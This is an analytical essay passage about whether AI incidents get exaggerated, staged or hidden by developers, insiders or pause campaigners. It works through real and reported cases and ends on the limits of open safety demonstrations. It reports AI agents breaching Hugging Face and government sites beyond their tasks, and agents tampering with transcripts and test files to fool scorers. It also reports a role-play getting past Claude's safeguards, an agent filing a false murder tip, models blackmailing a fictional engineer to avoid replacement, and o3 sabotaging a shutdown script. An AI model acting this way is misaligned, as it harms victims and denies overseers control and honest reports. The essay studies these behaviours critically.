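In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it has information-sharing agreements. He based the link to China on overlaps with earlier state-backed groups, the choice of targets, and the hackers' habit of mostly working nine to six and taking weekends off, but said he couldn't disclose everything. If his account is right, some outsiders could check the claim, but the public could not tell what they had found. No independent agency had confirmed the link to China when Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* appeared.

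The 80–90% figure is hard to assess. In one of the Anthropic report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and the person spends five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%. Elsewhere the company estimates the human share at 10–20% of "total effort", without explaining how it measured effort. Klein said that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did beforehand. Counting those hours would raise the human share, possibly by a lot.

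Klein also told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and that after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not probe them until a person had reviewed the list. Anthropic's announcement had described a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein's account is more modest and fits the worked examples better.

The announcement also said at first, incorrectly, that the AI made thousands of requests per second at its peak. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a note about the change. The original wording exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more, but it was probably a slip, since the full report gives the lower rate.

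Some of the scepticism was weak too. Dan Tentler, a security specialist interviewed for Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense. Anthropic's figure measures the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. The company reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, and that the attackers failed to breach most of their targets. Kevin Beaumont correctly objected that the hackers used ordinary tools, as Anthropic itself reported. Jen Easterly, a former director of America's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but asked it to share prompts, code samples and failures.

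Later evidence makes a campaign of this kind more plausible. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes attackers' scripts, logs and victims' source code that a security company found in an open online directory in June 2026. This was a separate intrusion, so it can't confirm Anthropic's percentages, but the evidence came from the attackers' own files rather than from the model's provider.

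Anthropic did gain from its announcement. The full report closes by advising security teams to use AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. Thirteen days after publication, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to the company that the incident "demonstrates" what a well-resourced state group can do with American AI. The letter repeated the caveat about fabricated findings but otherwise treated Anthropic's account as established. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reports that the committee invited Amodei to a hearing on 17 December. House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) lists Logan Graham, who runs the company's Frontier Red Team, as a witness instead of Amodei. The announcement, which the public couldn't check, led to Anthropic appearing before Congress as an expert witness within five weeks.

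The campaign probably happened, and Anthropic probably described it more strongly than its evidence supported. But the attackers were outsiders, so Anthropic could present itself as the company that caught them. Leaders whose own agents have broken into something are in a much worse position.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept some of its largest runs on hold longer. Kahn notes that the attack was only part of the reason, since OpenAI had also judged that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cyber risks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October.

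The developer reportedly withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from sale because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. A business choosing an agent would treat that as a defect, so the reason doesn't fit well with the view a cynic could take that the developer was advertising the model by calling it too dangerous to sell, as with GPT-2.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios, and an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was examining the whole industry. Axios reported that the FTC's probe began before OpenAI admitted its role, so the disclosure may not have prompted it. A safety non-profit also sued OpenAI, in a case the company calls "completely without merit".

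On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. An OpenAI agent had reached non-public Medicare statistics in June, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents. Australia began to consider tighter regulation.

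Despite these costs, a company might still gain from dramatising an incident. The search through the records would cost about $180 million if it ran for a year. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, so a story that raised its value by 1% would be worth almost $10 billion to its owners. A story that made investors expect lawsuits and delayed models could lower the value by as much, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had risen more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, to a reported $65 billion, with strong demand for its coding tools. With sales like that, Anthropic has less need of a scare to show that its models work than OpenAI had in 2019.

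### How quickly they told people

A developer that wanted attention for its incidents would look for them eagerly and announce them fast. The dates suggest otherwise.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, in public |
| Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September |
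| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI admitted that attack, but the Australian government did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. OpenAI took between ten and forty days to do so, and emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon agreed at the hearing that without this email the breach "might not have been discovered".

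He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. This is believable, but a company that had hoped to attract little notice would say the same. By October OpenAI could move faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to real-time monitoring. By then the prime minister had publicly criticised the earlier delay.

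In July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the Philadelphia police department's page for unsolved murders, it filled in a form claiming that it might have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam, so homicide detectives never received it.

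Anthropic took 72 days to find the incident and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Only the nine days could reflect a decision to wait, because the company hadn't noticed the incident before then. The 72 days still count against the theory that leaders dramatise incidents for marketing, because a leader looking for frightening material had an ideal example in the company's logs all summer. When Anthropic did publish the case, it described its agents' incidents as having "minimal real-world impact".

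So far the dates point to minimising more than inflating. But the sample is only three incidents, all of which somebody eventually disclosed. The table would not include an incident that a developer successfully hid, so the true delays are probably longer.

### Small failure, powerful model

A company can play down its own mistakes while emphasising how powerful its AI is. Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling an AI "rogue" does both, and Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, also calls such language convenient for developers.

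OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face credited the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and left out the security incident of 5 July. Anthropic's espionage report is a milder case. It gives a figure for Claude's share of the work but no start date for the campaign, so readers can't tell how long the attackers evaded Claude's safeguards. Anthropic does admit that a simple role-play was enough to get past them.

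The combination doesn't suit every audience. In Sydney, Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This made the agent seem less menacing, but it also raised the question of why OpenAI hadn't stopped an unsophisticated break-in. The breaches were different, so he may have been describing this one accurately. Still, a leader who was exaggerating an AI's capability to investors would have had to contradict himself at the inquiry, and reporters can compare the two statements.

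A useful sign of dramatisation is that a company gives figures for what the model did but only generalities about what its staff did. This isn't proof of bad faith, because engineers can often extract the model's actions from a log within days, while lawyers may want to review any account of human mistakes.

### What leaders control, and who could contradict them

Leaders decide which logs outsiders see, whether anyone else may run the model, and when the public hears about an incident. OpenAI used all three powers in the Hugging Face case in July 2026, and its choices set the limits of METR's investigation. A chief executive can also order an internal review and publish only its conclusions. On 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches of Australian government sites. That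 may well be right, but nobody outside the company could check the search.

An outside victim weakens this control. The Philadelphia police had their own record of the tip, including the time, 11:27 pm, so Anthropic could not have changed the date or claimed that detectives had acted on it. But the police record could not have shown that an AI wrote the tip, so Anthropic could have said nothing. Victims' records are therefore more useful for detecting that a developer has exaggerated an incident than that it has failed to disclose one.

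About thirty targets could have contradicted the espionage report, but Anthropic did not name them, and companies rarely want to discuss losing secrets to spies. The authorities and partners that received Anthropic's private indicators could also have objected, but they had little reason to publicly dispute the account of a company that was sending them useful warnings.

A developer's leaders have the most freedom to dramatise an incident that stays inside the company, such as a model that appears to resist shutdown during a test, because the account would not harm outsiders, who might otherwise demand a correction. The engineers who ran the test would be best placed to notice any exaggeration, since they know what the model did. Embedded evaluators could contradict the account if their agreements let them see the transcript. If the company is listed, securities law adds some risk, because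 investors can sue executives who knowingly mislead them about something that moves the share price.

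## How far could a single insider get?

A developer's employees often know its systems better than its leaders do, but they can't order anyone to keep quiet. Leaders can dramatise an incident by choosing which true facts to publish. An employee acting alone has to cause an incident or give their own account of one, while colleagues with access to the same systems may be watching.

### Why an insider might do it

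Some people who build AI think it could end in disaster, so an insider might stage or inflate an incident to force a pause. This would be hard to achieve alone. The Hugging Face attack was real and involved about 700 agents, yet afterwards OpenAI stopped only part of its training for a few weeks. An employee who wanted a longer halt would have to invent something worse, and there is no public record of anyone trying.

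A safety or security team could gain more modestly. If managers have refused its request for staff, an alarming log entry may help the next request. The team could describe a real oddity in the worst light, and nobody outside the company would hear of it.

Insiders with a grievance usually just do damage. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a cloud engineer named Brody who damaged a bank's systems after it fired him, then told police that someone had stolen his work laptop from his car. Insiders who want money have more reason to invent a story, because a ransom demand works only if the victim believes in the person making it.

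Blaming an AI for one's own mistake takes the least planning. Someone who deletes the wrong folder on a server where agents also work may only have to keep quiet while others assume an agent did it, and no one beyond a manager needs to be convinced. This is probably the most common of these motives and the least likely to leave a public record.

### The thief on the response team

In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at Ubiquiti, used his administrator's access to copy gigabytes of the company's confidential data because he wanted money. Ubiquiti, a New York maker of wireless equipment, was paying him close to $250,000 a year, and he was interviewing for another job. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he also changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed session files to make coworkers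 seem responsible.

Ubiquiti discovered the breach and put Sharp, whom it did not suspect, on the team dealing with it. In January he wrote to the company as an anonymous hacker, demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, for the files and the location of a supposed back door. Ubiquiti refused to pay. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* reports that three minutes before the deadline Sharp, still posing as the hacker, sent an employee a link to a public folder of stolen data.

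Two records led investigators to Sharp. He had hidden his internet address behind a VPN, which passes a user's traffic through its own computers. One night his home connection failed, and when it came back a log recorded his real address while he was copying code. The other record was a payment for the VPN subscription, made from his PayPal account in July 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*. Sharp told the FBI that someone else must have used the account.

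The FBI searched Sharp's home on 24 March 2021. Within days he was talking to journalists as an anonymous whistleblower, claiming that an unidentified hacker had gained full control of Ubiquiti's Amazon cloud accounts. Ubiquiti's shares fell by about 20% over 30 and 31 March, cutting the company's value by more than $4 billion. Sharp also tried to get regulators in America and abroad to investigate.

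The story was convincing partly because some of it was true. Somebody had stolen the data, and The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* reports that Ubiquiti confirmed the extortion attempt days after the first article. A reporter who checked those parts would have found them correct and might have trusted the rest. Krebs on Security (2022), which broke the story, eventually removed its articles and apologised to Ubiquiti, explaining that Sharp had been its only source.

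Ubiquiti hinted within days of the first article that the culprit knew its cloud systems intimately, but the public did not learn Sharp's name until his arrest that December. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 and received six years in prison. The judge rejected his claim that the theft began as an "unsanctioned security drill", according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023). An employee caught provoking an AI incident would probably also claim it was only a test.

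### Faults that could pass for the machine's

According to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a Taiwanese news report, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was training a model in the summer of 2024 when the results began to swing between good and bad. Its engineers could not find out why. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a poor setting or faulty data, so engineers would normally suspect those before a colleague.

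ByteDance concluded that an intern surnamed Tian had altered code to attack the project because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. Tian repeatedly denied it, said another intern was to blame, and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him.

The rumours did inflate the case. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* mentions claims that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors. The headline of Rogelberg's (2024) *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance called such figures exaggerated and said that only one research project had suffered, though it had reasons to play down the damage. Its lawsuit is a better guide, because a company suing for damages has little reason to understate them. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance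 sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, report a claim for 8 million yuan, about a ninth of the $10 million in the headline.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese report that draws on a Bloomberg interview from October 2026. In the interview Tian admitted shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and called it tit for tat. That is a smaller offence than secretly altering code so that a model trains badly. ByteDance's account explains the erratic results better, but the court awarded only one sixteenth of the damages the company asked for, and the published accounts of the judgment do not show whose version the court accepted. By then Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up, so the affair had not ruined him.

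Another Chinese insider faced much harsher consequences. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes how a Beijing engineer surnamed Wang logged in to a server cluster that his department had already left, entered a command to delete every file in another team's directory, and went home. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it and destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including models and training material.

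Wang said he had thought the files were useless. But prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance run models on the company's machines, and they concluded that he deleted the files to make room for those models. More than a month after the deletion, he told the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. He was sentenced to five years and ten months. Wang didn't blame an AI, but someone in his position now could, since coding agents have wiped databases on their own. Investigators would need to check which account issued the command and whether any agent's transcript contains it.

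On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies on X when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. Many users took this for a malfunction. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The company said the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

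xAI said the person had got round its code review. It did not name anyone or publish the record of the change. In February 2025 the company had also blamed a single employee, that time for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa himself, so some critics doubted that a junior member of staff was responsible. A company can blame a rogue employee as conveniently as a rogue AI, and outsiders need the same kind of evidence to check either story. xAI did start publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders compare versions but doesn't show who wrote a line.

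### The anthrax letters

The most serious accusation against an insider who may have wanted support for his own work concerns the 2001 anthrax attacks, not AI, and is still disputed. In September and October that year, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Coming a few weeks after the 11 September attacks, the letters included the words "Death to America", which suggested that Islamist terrorists had sent them.

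The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Like Sharp, he had helped with the response; he examined spores from one of the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence. In its 2010 summary of the case, the Justice Department argued that his vaccine programme was failing and that he hoped an attack would revive it. Interest in the vaccine did revive after the letters, but it would have done so whoever sent them.

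The department relied heavily on genetic evidence that several unusual variants in the letter spores also appeared in a flask Ivins looked after. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies found this link weaker than the department had claimed, partly because the variants might have arisen separately in different batches. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it did not assess whether Ivins was guilty.

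Entry records also showed that Ivins was in his laboratory unusually late on evenings before the letters were mailed, but not what he did there. Colleagues who knew the work doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. The case against him is substantial but circumstantial, so it is weak evidence for any claim that defenders stage attacks to win funding.

### What one person can't control

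Sharp could change some of Ubiquiti's logs, but not PayPal's, and he couldn't keep his home IP address out of every record. Wang had enough access to delete another team's work, but his acquaintance had a copy of their conversation. An insider at an AI developer would have the same difficulty, because the company records who logs in and changes code, and the cloud host, the victim and various contractors keep their own records.

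The next obstacle is colleagues, several of whom usually share the code for a training run or safety test and can repeat the test if the result looks strange. ByteDance's engineers noticed the trouble, though they were slow to find the cause. A person who secretly provokes an incident also needs it to hold the public's interest without leading a colleague to rerun the test.

A large agent incident leaves far more data than one person could plausibly produce. About 1,200 agents were on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, including the 700 that joined the attack, and they left more than 70,000 messages and files. Someone who wrote one a minute for eight hours a day would need 146 working days to produce that many. A language model could write the text much faster, but the actions described in it would still need matching entries on Hugging Face's servers. Running 1,200 agents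 would also use compute that others at the insider's company could measure.

These obstacles are smaller for smaller incidents. A single test transcript or one line in a system prompt leaves little evidence to cross-check, and if the event stays inside the company, no outside victim has separate logs. An insider could probably get a small false incident believed for days or weeks, perhaps longer if managers found the story useful. That can be long enough to do harm. In the Ubiquiti case, shareholders lost money within two days.

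### The employees who warned OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees gave an honest warning months before the July attack. They told senior executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a New York Times investigation from late September 2026 based partly on emails the Times had seen. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no further security measures.

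An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes such concerns seriously but needs to move faster. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, so it isn't a neutral party. But by OpenAI's own account of the attack, its monitoring failed to alert the people running the test, which supports the warning. The employees might also have gained from being heard, for example if more monitoring had meant more staff for their team. Even if an executive correctly suspected this motive, ignoring the emails could still have been a mistake.

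California's SB 53, which also sets the state's incident-reporting duties, protects some employees who give warnings of this kind. A developer may not punish them for reporting their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

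SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. It also does not cover disclosures to reporters. A complaint about a badly monitored hacking test might go unprotected because the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, unless the employee could show that the company was breaking the safety framework it had published under the law.

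The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, whatever their motives and even if the report turns out to be wrong. It protects disclosures to the press only in certain cases, for example when someone has already told the authorities and they did nothing. Member states must punish anyone who knowingly reports something false, so Sharp would have had no protection under the directive.

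### Telling a true warning from a false one

Sharp and the OpenAI employees all spoke to journalists anonymously and accused their employers of handling security badly. The useful differences between them were in facts a reporter could check. A reader could not have told from the tone of the first news story whom to believe.

| What to check | Sharp's story | The OpenAI warnings |
|---|---|---|
| When the person first raised it | After the FBI had searched his home | Months before the attack |
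| Who else could confirm it | Nobody; he was the only source | A second employee |
| What documents existed | The theft was real, but nothing showed an outside hacker | Emails with executives' replies |
| What happened later | The evidence led back to him | Agents escaped tests that OpenAI had failed to monitor properly |

The first row helps most, because an email sent months before an event can't have been written afterwards to excuse it. It isn't conclusive, since someone planning to stage an incident could warn about it in advance to look wise afterwards. The second and third rows can mislead too. Two friends may tell the same lie, and an honest employee may have no documents because taking them would break the law.

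Some warnings can be tested without trusting the person who gives them. Also in July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the researchers' efforts "pretty sad" in a shared channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI could test their claim by following the steps they described. An employee's warning that a model behaved strangely once in an unrecorded run is much harder to test.

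A false whistleblower also hurts honest ones, because once people know that fakes exist, it is easier to dismiss true evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. A developer facing an awkward leak can point to Sharp, and will sometimes be right that the leak is false. If it does so while refusing to show the records that would settle the question, outsiders have reason to take the leak more seriously. Mistaken reports become more likely when managers ignore warnings from their own staff, because the next worried employee may go straight to a reporter, who may have no second source and no way to see the logs.

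## What could campaigners for a pause gain, and could they make it credible?

Campaigners for a pause work outside the AI companies and have no logs of their own. PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Stop AI, which two former PauseAI activists founded in 2024, wants a permanent ban. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* also describes ControlAI, which lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations. None of these groups sells AI, but a false incident would bring them attention and recruits, and perhaps a law restricting AI.

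### Why a warning shot matters

The disaster these groups warn about hasn't happened. After 1986, opponents of nuclear power could point to Chernobyl, but people who fear advanced AI have mostly had forecasts, and a warning shot would give them an event to point to.

Some campaigners for a pause also expect an AI incident. If many AI systems were each planning to act against people, each would have to guess when it was strong enough to succeed. The one that most overestimated its strength would act first and probably fail, so the public would see a failed attempt before a competent one. The argument depends on many such systems guessing separately, and it fails if AI improves so fast that no weak attempt comes first.

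Many people saw the attack on Hugging Face as the event they had been waiting for. The policy researcher Theo Bearman called it a "quintessential warning shot" in an article by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, the policy advocate who later saw an "AI society" in the agents' messages, stressed that nobody had misused the AI, which had hacked a company to do well on an exam. He concluded that testing models just before release isn't enough, and that the government needs to see what companies are building.

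The evidence supports his conclusion, since OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to a model it had not released. But his account of the motive, which followed OpenAI's first post, was wrong. METR found five weeks later that the agents could already produce passing answers. Platformer admitted making the same mistake. Campaigners who rely on a company's first account will repeat any errors in it.

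Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went much further in a personal post. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She compared the attack with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when single agents edited their own test files, and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure was her judgment of how far the agents' conduct had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, but a careless reader could easily mistake it for the probability of a takeover.

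Cotra also expects that agents will probably be able, within six months, to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Later models could then join the operation. She concedes that the agents she studied made little effort to hide from people, because they were tampering with transcripts to fool an automatic scorer. She worries that the next group will hide better, so the world may not get another warning this clear. Her description of the attack is based on transcripts that she and her colleagues examined. Her forecast, which she presents as her own opinion, relies on one incident and assumes that the next jump will be as large.

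*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay on the attack, calls it a warning shot that "might well be the jolt society needs". Such hopes invite suspicion because anyone who wants a jolt has a motive to create one. But campaigners who expect more warning shots can wait for them. Those who agree with Cotra that this may be the last clear one have more reason to make the most of it, which would mean inflating a real incident rather than staging a new one.

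Some critics think this has already happened. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, wrote on X that words like "rogue" and "loss of human control" hide the fact that the AI was doing a task people had given it. Her warning about the vocabulary is fair, but it goes too far in this case, because METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their tasks.

### What the groups' rules cover

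PauseAI lists honesty and "transparency by default" among its values. Its *Protesters Code of Conduct* requires nonviolence and obedience to the law, and asks members to report breaches. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids knowingly false reports, but only in complaints about other members' behaviour. None of these texts specifically forbids inventing an AI incident. The honesty clause promises not to "sugarcoat" the message, which guards against understating the danger as members see it. Only the word "honesty" itself covers exaggeration. The values also give members a practical reason for restraint by telling them to be extra careful not to look crazy.

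Stop AI breaks the law on purpose and in public. In its proposal, the group describes barricading the entrances of AI companies and promises, "We will never turn violent." The proposal has no rule about deception by members. But the group wants governments to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, partly because people can no longer tell what is real, so faking an incident would be embarrassing for it. It plans to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, or about 12 million people in the United States. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its methods with those of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

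*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that members expected to go to trial and plead necessity, the defence that a person committed a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. In February 2025 members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of them. A jury convicted one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, the following year, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Her necessity plea failed, although the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and that the judge threw out one of the four charges on free-speech grounds. Her protest depended on the public knowing who had done it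 and why, which the people behind a hoax would have to hide.

The known violations of these rules involved violence or threats. In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, allegedly assaulted another member, and callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes Stop AI as saying he had "betrayed our core values". The group also warned the authorities and the AI companies. In April 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he was still missing.

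She was writing after a 20-year-old man had allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, and the group said none of them explicitly called for violence. Both groups said he had never been a member, and both condemned the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that insisting that extinction is imminent can push anxious young followers to extremes even without a call for violence.

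No member of these groups is known to have invented an AI incident. The violent cases still matter because a group's rules don't bind everyone who shares its fears. A lone sympathiser is more likely to be behind a hoax than an organisation with a reputation to protect.

*You can't trust violence* argues that terrorism would backfire by helping critics discredit the movement and giving governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. An exposed hoax would hurt nobody physically, but it would also help critics discredit the movement.

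### Poisoned chocolate and a sunken oil estimate

On 17 November 1984, the deputy news editor of the Sunday Mirror phoned Scotland Yard about a call he had just taken from the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a British network of activists who broke into laboratories and farms. Two days later, a minister told the Commons that the caller had said Mars bars throughout the country contained rat poison (Hansard, 1984). The ALF complained that Mars paid for tooth-decay experiments on monkeys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Militancy Rises Among Animal Rights Activists*.

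A letter followed, with a supposedly poisoned bar. According to OODA Loop, people found notes inside wrappers in six English towns, and shops withdrew millions of bars for checking. The claim was a hoax, according to an archive's note on *Alive & Kicking* (1984), an anarchist newsletter from Cambridge whose cover alluded to the affair.

The claim had an enormous immediate effect because nobody could safely wait for proof. Anyone can tamper with a chocolate bar, so the claim was believable without evidence of special access, and taking bars off the shelves did far less harm than a death would have. The ALF lost little credibility, since it already had a reputation for crime and did not depend on officials trusting it, and it carried on its campaign. Parliament responded in 1986 by making it a crime in Britain to falsely claim to have contaminated goods in order to cause alarm or financial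 loss.

Greenpeace had much more to lose in 1995. Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil-storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic, and Greenpeace activists occupied it at the end of April. In June Greenpeace announced that it estimated from its samples that about 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board, while Shell had said about 50. Drivers in Germany were already boycotting Shell's petrol stations, and on 20 June Shell abandoned the plan.

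That September Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, wrote to Shell to apologise. The activists had taken their samples from a pipe leading to the storage tanks rather than from the tanks. Independent inspectors later found roughly 75 to 100 tonnes, so Greenpeace's figure was more than fifty times too high. This looks like an honest mistake, which makes the estimate an inflated claim rather than a hoax.

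The mistake probably didn't decide the outcome, because the boycott had started before Greenpeace published the figure, but it still hurt Greenpeace. Television news executives conceded that summer that they had relied too heavily on the group's own footage, and industry spokesmen have cited the error ever since. Melchett limited the damage by apologising before the inspectors reported. The campaign survived the error, and three years later the governments around the north-east Atlantic agreed to ban dumping most such structures.

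Like Greenpeace, a pause group asks the press and politicians to believe its account of a technical danger that they can't easily measure, and it would lose their trust if it were caught lying. Greenpeace recovered from an error that it corrected itself, but an invented attack would be much harder to apologise for.

Campaigners also have enemies who might fake an incident in their name. After bombs wrecked two British researchers' cars in June 1990, John Newberry-Street, who ran a pro-hunting group, admitted staging fake bombings so that people would blame animal-rights activists. He received nine months in prison, according to Animal People's *Direct actions and agents provocateur* (2001). A claim that a pause group faked an AI incident therefore needs checking as carefully as the incident itself.

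### Open demonstrations

Researchers often set up alarming AI behaviour deliberately and say so. Two such demonstrations from 2025 became famous, and in both cases much of the public heard a version that sounded more like a provoked incident than the researchers' own account did.

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails saying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and others revealing that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave the model a choice between blackmail and accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it tended to use other methods, such as emailing pleas to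 managers.

Headlines reported that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline, but the engineer, the affair and the company were all fictional.

A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Most of them sometimes resorted to blackmail in the same kind of situation, but the rate varied greatly with the set-up. In one version, Claude blackmailed the fictional executive in 96% of runs, and in 37% when the instructions told it not to do such things. In another, it did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it thought it was being tested.

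Critics objected that putting a secret affair and a looming deadline together in a short set of emails makes blackmail almost the obvious next step in the story. The researchers acknowledged this weakness and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The criticism affects how often we should expect blackmail outside a test, but not the finding that models would resort to it despite an instruction not to.

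Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour to warn the public and policymakers, is closer to the campaigners. Also in May 2025, it had models solve simple maths problems by running commands on a computer. Partway through, they saw a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. News stories reported that an OpenAI model had refused to switch off when told to, and many readers never learned that o3 had not sabotaged the script in the other 93 runs with that instruction.

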